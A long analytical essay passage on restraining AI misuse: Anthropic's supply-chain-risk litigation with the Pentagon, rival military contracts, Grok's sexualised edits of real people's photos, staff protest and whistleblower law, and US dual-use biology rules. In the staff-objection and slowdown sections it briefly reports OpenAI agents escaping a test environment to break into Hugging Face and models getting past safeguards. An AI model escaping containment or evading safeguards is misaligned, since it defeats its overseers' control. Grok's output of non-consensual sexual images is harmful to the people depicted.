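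On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the panel's ruling may not be final.

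For now, the Department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply chain activities. He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two limits in the court record.

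### A vendor's limits and an elected government's authority

The government's argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the armed forces, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If a supplier can forbid lawful military uses, a private company gains part of a power that the Constitution gives to elected officials. Michael made a commercial version of this argument in February, when he complained about a company that sells AI to the Department and then won't "let it do Department of War things".

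Anthropic's limits also raise a practical worry, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to decide whether to grant an exception. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Department could call them in real time to ask for one, presumably to offer flexibility. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

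Anthropic argues that a manufacturer can decline to sell its product for a job the product can't do safely. Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. "Lawful" is also a weaker assurance than it sounds, because the executive branch interprets many of the relevant laws for itself, often in secret, and Congress wrote most surveillance law before AI could search and combine records on a vast scale.

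Both sides accept that the Department may stop using Claude and find a supplier with fewer conditions, but they disagree about what else it may do to a company that refuses to loosen its conditions. Lin said in March that it was not for her court to answer who should decide which military uses are safe, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Secretary's powers under one statute. So neither court has said that developers must allow every lawful use or given them a right to remain suppliers on their own terms.

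The government's argument justifies buying from someone else, but it doesn't obviously justify stopping contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department, a much heavier penalty that smaller developers might not survive. Seventeen former national security officials made this point when they asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. They included senior members of earlier Democratic administrations, so they are not neutral, but the incentive they describe doesn't depend on who is in office.

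### OpenAI's agreement and the substitution argument

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February, hours after the government acted against Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). The obvious objection to Anthropic's refusal is that if another supplier will do the work, Anthropic loses money and influence by refusing, and the public still gets the same use of AI.

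OpenAI's published terms complicate that objection. The company said it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons, along with high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. But the contract language it released allowed the Department to use the models for "all lawful purposes", and barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI said within days that it had added wording against the intentional domestic surveillance of US persons.

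The companies therefore named similar uses but defined their limits differently. Anthropic wanted a ban that would hold whatever the law allowed. On weapons, OpenAI's clause follows the law and the Department's own policy, so the Department could loosen part of the limit by changing its policy. OpenAI argued that it had better protection in practice, because its models would run only on cloud servers, it would control the safety filters, and security-cleared employees would be involved. That is a reasonable argument, given that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its own limits. In a leaked internal memo that Lin quotes, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was not a disinterested judge of a rival's contract.

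Whether a refusal prevents a use depends on how good the substitutes are, how quickly the customer can switch and what conditions the replacement supplier imposes. The Department did not find switching easy. It threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and kept negotiating after the designation. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the Department also used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. Lin noted that officials across the government were meanwhile discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model for cybersecurity. This suggests that a leading developer's refusal can at least delay what a customer wants to do, which matters if Congress or the courts use the time to set rules.

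The advantage shrinks as rivals catch up. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" wording in all the Department's AI contracts, so the Department needs only one capable supplier to accept that wording. The Department would find it much harder to get around a refusal by every leading developer, but each developer would gain by being the one that agreed.

The refusal may also have influenced the terms of the replacement contract. Anthropic had spent weeks talking publicly about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then published limits on both and tightened one of them under criticism. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI might have asked for the same limits anyway, but it is the best available sign that a refusal can do more than move a contract from one company to another.

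Nobody outside the government can observe whether the Department wanted Claude for either of the disputed uses. Officials objected to a private company having a veto, and they could object to that without planning any surveillance or autonomous attack. If they had no such plans, Anthropic's limits prevented nothing in the short run, and if they did, another company's model may now be used for that work under a classified contract. Using Claude for mass surveillance would have been misuse while the contract banned it, but authorised under the wording the Department wanted.

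### Grok and the sexualised images

The customer in the military dispute wanted permission, but most misuse involves customers who don't ask. One case shows how developers with different stated purposes dealt with such customers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it exists to understand the universe. In late December 2025, users of X, the social network Musk also controls, began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly under the original pictures. Some of the images appeared to show children.

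xAI's usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The figure is rough because the group scaled it up from a sample of 20,000 images, but even a tenth of it would mean that the rule was having almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on its network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters journalists who tested Grok after the change still got sexualised images in response to most of their requests, including some in which they said the person had not agreed. They put the same or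 similar requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which declined.

The rivals' missions may not explain their better results in the Reuters tests, although OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity fits badly with humiliating strangers, and a mission to understand the universe has no particular bearing on it. All these companies had rules against sexual images of real people who had not consented, so their stated policies differed far less than their enforcement did. WIRED had also reported in December that people were using ChatGPT and Gemini to turn ordinary photographs of women into bikini pictures. The Reuters tests came after weeks of scandal, when every developer had a reason to tighten its filters.

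There are also too few companies, and they differ too much in their founders, products and business models, for any comparison to isolate the effect of their missions. Grok was built into a social network, where a user could request an image in a public reply and thousands of people could see it. xAI marketed a "spicy" setting for its image tools, and Musk had long promoted Grok as less restricted than its competitors. Google and Meta had older legal and safety departments and risked losing advertisers. Anthropic's stated purpose is the most explicitly about safety, but it did not offer a photographic image generator, so its clean record is not evidence of whether its mission would have prevented misuse.

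Comparing xAI at two points in time is a little more informative. Its purpose and the substance of its rule on pornographic images of real people were the same in late January as in December. Over those weeks the company restricted Grok twice, both times under public pressure, and the broader restriction came after two countries had blocked the chatbot and a regulator had opened an investigation.

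## Can staff stop misuse from inside?

xAI restricted Grok after governments and the public pressed it from outside. In principle its own employees could have acted sooner, since staff usually learn about a harmful product before anyone else and an AI company can't run without them. But an employer can dismiss them and hold them to confidentiality agreements. What they can stop depends on how far their profession, their colleagues and the law will back them.

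### Codes of ethics without a licence

Many countries require doctors, lawyers and some engineers to hold a licence. A licensing board can revoke that licence, and an employee who refuses an improper order can point out that any other licensed person would have to refuse it too. AI researchers don't need a licence to train a model, so they face no such threat and have no such protection. A company can replace a researcher who refuses with anyone who has the skills. The contrast is weaker for engineers than for doctors, because many US states let engineers who work for manufacturers practise without a licence.

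Two professional societies publish codes that cover AI work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) tells computing professionals to consider how their decisions could affect people, and to analyse carefully what effects may emerge from a system or from combining data. If a system is designed to cause harm, those responsible must make sure the harm is ethically justified. Professionals must also report signs of risk, and if leaders don't act, it "may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) commit to putting the safety, health and welfare of the public first and to promptly disclosing anything that might endanger the public.

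The heaviest penalty either society can impose is expulsion, and a researcher can do the same job without being a member. An article in Communications of the ACM describes the ACM code as aspirational guidance for all computing professionals, whatever their affiliation, but the society cannot discipline people who never joined. The code also does not settle which harms are justified, so an engineer who thinks a drone programme saves lives and a colleague who thinks it is murderous could both cite its clause about justified harm.

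McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half of them (29 students and 49 professionals) that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone worked through 11 scenarios, most of them based on dilemmas developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

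The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any scenario, among students or professionals. One scenario resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that detected official tests and cut pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

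The experiment measured what people said they would do, not what they did, and its groups of 30 to 60 people were small enough to hide a moderate effect. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the study compared a named code with a general call to behave well. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and some that found no effect. The experiment suggests only that a brief look at this code adds little.

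None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. Remembered cases may influence people more than written principles do. But the researchers didn't decide which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may be more careful anyway. At Volkswagen, engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities.

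### Objecting to a manager

Objecting is the easiest step an employee can take, but leaders can overrule an objection without immediate consequences. In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures. In a testing accident that July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

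The Times saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees gave a warning. It is much less clear that heeding it would have prevented the break-in, because they complained about monitoring in general and did not predict this particular failure. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

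Although the break-in was not misuse, the warnings are relevant to misuse because a company that can't see what its agents are doing may also fail to notice a theft. Five people told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They said that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and later shared it with some directors. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, and they disagree about whether the memo was a reason.

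OpenAI told Reuters that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories, and that its main repository did not contain its models' trained parameters. It also said its recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". One source said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. If so, the change came years after the first complaints and a few weeks after the break-in.

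A later objection had a better result. In late September OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. By then OpenAI had admitted that another model had got past its new safeguards, and federal, state and local officials were questioning the company. Executives had more to lose by ignoring a warning than before July, which probably explains the different outcome better than anything about the researchers who raised the concerns.

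### Refusing the work

Refusing an assignment is riskier, since a manager can treat it as misconduct. It is also an option only for employees who are given harmful assignments. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked on routing power efficiently through electrical grids. The day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, she stopped working by using sick leave and holiday, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The contract went ahead. Her stoppage was unlikely to prevent it, because the Pentagon did not depend on her work on grids.

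General-purpose models weaken this form of protest. Engineers building a targeting system for a particular customer can refuse to continue. But when a company sells that customer access to a model it also sells to everyone else, hardly anyone has a military assignment to refuse. Thousands of people have contributed to the model, most of them before anyone signed the contract.

### Google and the weapons pledge

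Organising spreads the risk of protest among many people, and Google has the longest record of staff organising. In 2018 it had a Pentagon contract under Project Maven, which used AI to recognise objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and twelve resigned, according to Clubic's *Google face à une fronde interne sur l'usage militaire de son IA* (2026). Google let the contract lapse, then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

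The protest constrained Google for several years, but it didn't end Maven or stop the use staff objected to. Palantir took over the work. Its Maven system now helps military personnel identify potential targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised not to use the laboratory's technology for military or surveillance purposes. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of its staff, wrote that any involvement with the military conflicted with "our mission" and the company's stated principles. They asked leaders to cut off military users and set up a new internal body to keep them out. Four employees had seen no meaningful reply by August, according to البوابة التقنية's *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية* (2024), an Arabic-language summary of TIME magazine's reporting.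 Google said that it was keeping to its AI principles. Earlier that year, it had fired dozens of employees who protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote a post that cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Staff could still quote DeepMind's general aim of benefiting humanity, but they could no longer cite the one sentence on what Google would not build. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which ran on Google's Gemini models.

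The next dispute was about classified networks. Early in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist military pressure to loosen their restrictions (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Signing across companies was a sensible response to what happened with Maven. But OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February, and Google made one two months later.

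On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. They argued that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" because Google could not see what happened on a classified network (Financial Express, *'We call on you, Sundar'*, 2026). Google signed the contract within hours. It allows "any lawful government purpose". It restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions.

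The protest was smaller than in 2018, at well under 1% of Google's workforce against roughly 4 or 5% for the Maven petition. About two-fifths of the signatories came from DeepMind, according to NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*, which is not many more people than had signed there in 2024. A third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of reprisals, so the number who agreed may have been much larger. Google also had more to lose by refusing, because it had rebuilt its defence business and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Two episodes aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered most.

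Google authorised this military use, so the protests against it mostly test whether staff can change what leaders permit. What leaders permit also affects how staff can oppose misuse. Under the 2018 pledge, a weapons project would have broken the company's own rules, and employees could have reported it as a breach. Since Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, they have had to argue that approving such a project is bad judgement.

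### Resigning

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety there, describes lobbying senior colleagues, including the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and drafting a framework of limits for government contracts that nobody at the company evaluated. He says senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, but that it then quietly signed. He resigned in June. A Google director left over the same contracts that month (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, and Liguori followed in October.

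None of these departures is known to have changed the contract. A resignation can make the next decision easier for leaders by removing someone who would have objected. Resignations mainly inform the public. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI, and that Liguori spoke despite restrictions in her employment contract. Liguori also said that staff were scared of retaliation. Google replied that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

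Liguori came to think that petitions weren't enough. "We should have gone on strike this year", she said, as quoted by HR NEWS in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. The best evidence for her view comes from OpenAI, where nearly all the staff threatened to leave in November 2023 and got their dismissed chief executive reinstated within days. But those employees were trying to keep a leader rather than restrain one, and they had a financial interest in his return. Nobody has yet shown that staff would take a comparable risk to stop a harmful use that their company profits from.

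### Reporting outside, and whom the law protects

An employee who takes a concern outside the company risks dismissal, a lawsuit and a reputation that puts off future employers. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called in a letter for a "right to warn" and better protection for whistleblowers (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*, the Guardian). California passed a law providing some of that protection in September 2025. The letter may have influenced the law, though legislators had their own reasons to act.

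That law, SB 53, also requires the developers of the most powerful models to publish information about their safety practices. It gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Under the text published by FindLaw, a developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Other employees can report violations of the law, including SB 53, under California's general whistleblower rules.

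The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that this excludes a cyberattack that a person directs, however large. A safety researcher who fears that criminals will use a model to attack hospitals would therefore have to show that the company had broken some law, for instance by not following its own published safety framework.

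The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which rules out the main complaint of Google's protesters unless they can point to something illegal. The OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring are a harder case. LawAI notes that the law protects a warning that a critical incident might happen only if the danger also reaches the catastrophic threshold. Neither of these protections covers an employee who goes to a journalist.

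| Person | California since January 2026 | EU since August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee responsible for the risk of critical incidents | Can report catastrophic danger and breaches of law | Can report breaches of the AI Act |
| Other employee | Can report breaches of law only | Can report breaches of the AI Act |
| Contractor | Generally unprotected, though some long-term contractors might count as employees in court | Can report breaches of the AI Act |
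| Shareholder or director who isn't an employee | Unprotected | Can report breaches of the AI Act |

The gap for contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour, so they may be the first to discover that a model will help someone poison people. Employees of outside evaluation firms are also unprotected in California, for the same reason.

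Large developers in California must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to directors every quarter. This could have helped the OpenAI employees, whose warnings went to executives with a release date to meet. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, so the stronger deterrent is a lawsuit, in which the employee can win damages and legal fees.

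EU law protects more kinds of people, but only when they report breaches of EU law. Its Whistleblowing Directive covers contractors as well as employees, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). According to eucrim, the Office promises to tell whistleblowers within 14 working days whether it can handle their case, and normally to report back within three months.

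The AI Office also has more power to act on a report than California does. Since the same date it has been able to demand documents, get access to models, order corrective measures and fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no lawbreaking.

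European whistleblower protection also has gaps. Member states have to write the directive into national law, and the European Commission found in 2024 that several had done so inadequately, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. DeepMind's staff in London must rely on British law. The Californian and European protections are too recent for anyone to know whether they work, and a successful confidential report might never become public.

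### Asking the government for a way to slow down

Even a well-protected employee can restrain only one company, and Project Maven showed how easily the work can move to another. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies addressed this problem in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026. They wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. To make a slowdown possible, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

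Unlike the Google petitions, the statement had signatories whom staff would normally be petitioning, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This helps to show that the concern is widespread among people who know the technology, but we can learn little from it about whether staff can make a reluctant employer do anything.

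The signatories also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

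OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). On the day of publication, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the industry might have to pace development. But he was talking about the Hugging Face break-in, which he said had already forced OpenAI to pause its own training (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). When OpenAI announced in September that it was pausing training of its most advanced models, that also followed an escape by one of them.

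Companies could easily endorse the employees' statement because it asked the US government, not them, to act first. It is therefore hard to credit the statement with any particular pause.

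## Do the rules for dual-use research reach AI?

The AI employees who signed the July 2026 statement wanted the government to help restrain work that no company would slow down alone. Biology already has such a system. For more than a decade, the US government has attached conditions to biology funding that assign duties to particular people, from the scientist who leads a project to the official who certifies the grant application. These conditions mostly apply to AI only when someone wants to make a physical organism or toxin from a computer's output. They usually don't cover training a model, sharing it or using it to design things.

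### From the Fink report to the 2024 policy

The rules grew out of a 2004 report by a US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or a disease easier to spread, and recommended that other scientists review such experiments first. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the policies that followed. A 2012 policy told federal agencies to look for dual-use research among the projects they funded, and a 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions part of that responsibility. Both used a list of 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Guidance in 2017 added a review of work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic.

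In 2024 the government merged these rules into one policy with a wider scope, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order called for a replacement policy and halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, then ended its support for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight. It suspended its support for the rest, according to the University of Maine's *research compliance* page.

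All these policies relied on the government's power as a funder. That power gives it a lot of influence over university biologists, who depend on grants, but very little over the companies that train the most capable AI models with their own money.

### What the July 2026 policy requires

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere, and for life-sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or individual of concern.

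Research is dangerous gain-of-function if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Research that merely could lead to one of these outcomes is "potential" gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after a review.

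Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier federal rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new definition covers any biological agent. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that most of the seven categories were already in the Fink report. He welcomes case-by-case oversight of the grey areas because no list can cover everything biologists might do. Such oversight is an advantage if AI starts to produce agents that nobody has seen before.

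A proposal passes through several hands:

1. **The investigator**, who leads the project, decides whether it meets the definitions and attests to the answer in writing. If it might, the investigator and the institution's review panel weigh the risks and benefits before applying.
2. **The institution** sets up that panel, with at least five members who have relevant expertise in the life sciences. It also names an official who certifies that each application is accurate.
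3. **The funding agency** checks the attestations. If it is considering a project with potential gain-of-function risks, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
4. **The independent review body**, which serves all the agencies, makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. The agency then decides.

The duties continue after a project is funded. If the project begins to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours. The independent body may audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which investigators said their work wasn't risky, but the wording doesn't require it to audit any.

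The penalties apply to oversights as well as dishonesty. An investigator who fails to recognise and report unexpected gain-of-function work can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and so can the institution. Grant terms must also say that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. Mondaq notes that this creates legal risk under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. Private individuals can sue under it on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A technician who spots a false attestation therefore has a legal route and a financial reason to expose it, and few AI employees have anything comparable.

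Most of this system is not yet running. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline. No agency guidance seems to have appeared by early December, and in late November Harvard Medical School, in its list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, was still telling institutions to watch for it. Research that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous remains on hold.

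### The exemption for work on computers

The policy says that "in silico" research, which is done entirely by computer, is "not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". The exemption covers building models and software, and even using them to design new biological agents. If a proposal includes plans to make one of those agents and the result would meet the definitions, the policy applies in full.

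For the computational stage, the White House's science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy gives the group no power to stop a project. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the monitoring as the administration's alternative to banning funds for biological research that uses AI.

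The case for the exemption is that a computer design can't infect anyone. The same model may also help thousands of people make medicines, and making a working agent has historically been much harder than designing one, as sceptics of the drug-design experiment argued. Laboratories are also easy to regulate because they have an address, a budget and a supplier of materials.

A review at the laboratory stage doesn't restrain an outsider who copies the design or downloads the model and works where American grant conditions don't apply. How much this matters depends on whether design or laboratory work is the harder part of making a weapon, and AI may change which is harder. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined other technology leaders and scientists in an open letter warning that the "knowledge barriers" to biological weapons could erode.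 They asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Like laboratory review, this is a check on the physical stage, and it places the burden on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers.

The exception for entities of concern depends on who takes part, not on what the model can do. It makes a crop-science model ineligible for funding if a federally funded team trains it in a country of concern, but it does not bar funding for a toxin-design model that Americans build in the United States.

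#### A protein-design model, from computer to laboratory

Suppose a university applies for a federal grant to train a model that designs proteins. The policy counts bioinformatics as life-sciences research, so the lead investigator must attest that the project isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. She can do so truthfully because the definition requires research with a biological agent and she is working only with data. Nobody has to review what the model could design, and she can probably publish its trained parameters. The policy tells institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but that instruction doesn't mention models or say who should judge them.

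She then asks for money to build some of the designs. Most are enzymes that break down plastic, which raise no concern, so she makes another negative attestation. A few are variants of a bacterial toxin that she hopes will kill tumour cells. The policy treats toxins as biological agents, and a variant could be more harmful or harder to detect. She now has to go through the university's panel, the agency and the independent body.

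To make any of the proteins, she will probably order synthetic DNA, which is subject to another check. From 13 July 2027, researchers with NIH funding must buy it from suppliers that meet a new federal standard. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, those suppliers must, among other things, screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Screening works best on sequences that resemble known threats, so an unfamiliar design could get through.

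A company with no federal funding could train the same model and build the same toxins without any attestation, panel or independent review. The policy strongly encourages such companies to adopt equivalent oversight, and failure to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal funding and contracts. That might persuade a company that hopes for a government contract. A university that does the work with private money must report it to its main federal funder every year, but the funding ban doesn't apply.

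The government acknowledges the gap and says in a footnote that stopping all such research by American organisations would require legislation. The DNA screening rules have the same limit. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, urges Congress to extend the rules.

Other laws do bind the company. It is a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, and anyone who holds certain listed pathogens and toxins must follow federal security rules. But neither requires a well-meaning company to consider, before it builds a new toxin, how someone else could use it, because the criminal law depends on the developer's intent and the security rules cover only what is on the list.

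NIH is also rewriting its biosafety rules, but the draft would not cover AI models. In a table of proposed changes, NIH (2026) would extend the rules from genetic-engineering research to biohazards in general, but only for research in laboratory settings.

### Does review by role work?

The system depends on people in particular jobs recognising dangerous work and saying so. Gillum and colleagues studied some of them at a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024, when institutions were preparing for that year's policy. The 45 participants included biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers from universities, medical institutes and federal laboratories. Gillum's team recorded the discussions and sorted more than 200,000 words of transcript by theme.

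The participants supported the policy's aims but doubted they could carry it out. They said it left key terms undefined, the agencies had given them little practical guidance, and the work was unfunded. One said that the people responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". Another worried that two institutions would read the same rules in opposite ways. Participants also feared that risky research would move to places with less oversight.

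The policy never took effect, so the workshop recorded only what people expected. The researchers invited participants through professional networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. But those complaints apply at least as strongly to the 2026 policy. ASPR, a health department agency, calls it "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Yet reviewers must now judge whether an experiment with any biological agent "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and two competent panels could easily disagree. A list is simple to apply but misses new dangers, which the broader test covers only if reviewers have good judgement.

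An investigator's rank can also distort a review. Gillum and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Basbug and others, which found that high-status investigators often resist safety requirements. They also cite earlier work by Gray and Silbey on how hierarchy and personal relationships affect whether compliance is real or only symbolic. Under the 2026 policy, investigators make the first judgement about their own projects. The institution must exclude panel members with conflicts of interest, but the remaining members may still work alongside an investigator whose grants help support the university.

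Declaring a risk means extra paperwork and perhaps months of delay, which gives investigators a reason to attest that there is none. But missing a risk can mean five years without funding. Frequent audits would strengthen the incentive to be careful, so how many the independent body carries out may matter more than the wording of the definitions.

Extending this system to AI models would also require different reviewers. The policy lists more than a dozen fields from which the independent body should draw members, including cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. AI isn't among them, though the body can add others.

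### What covers AI developers instead

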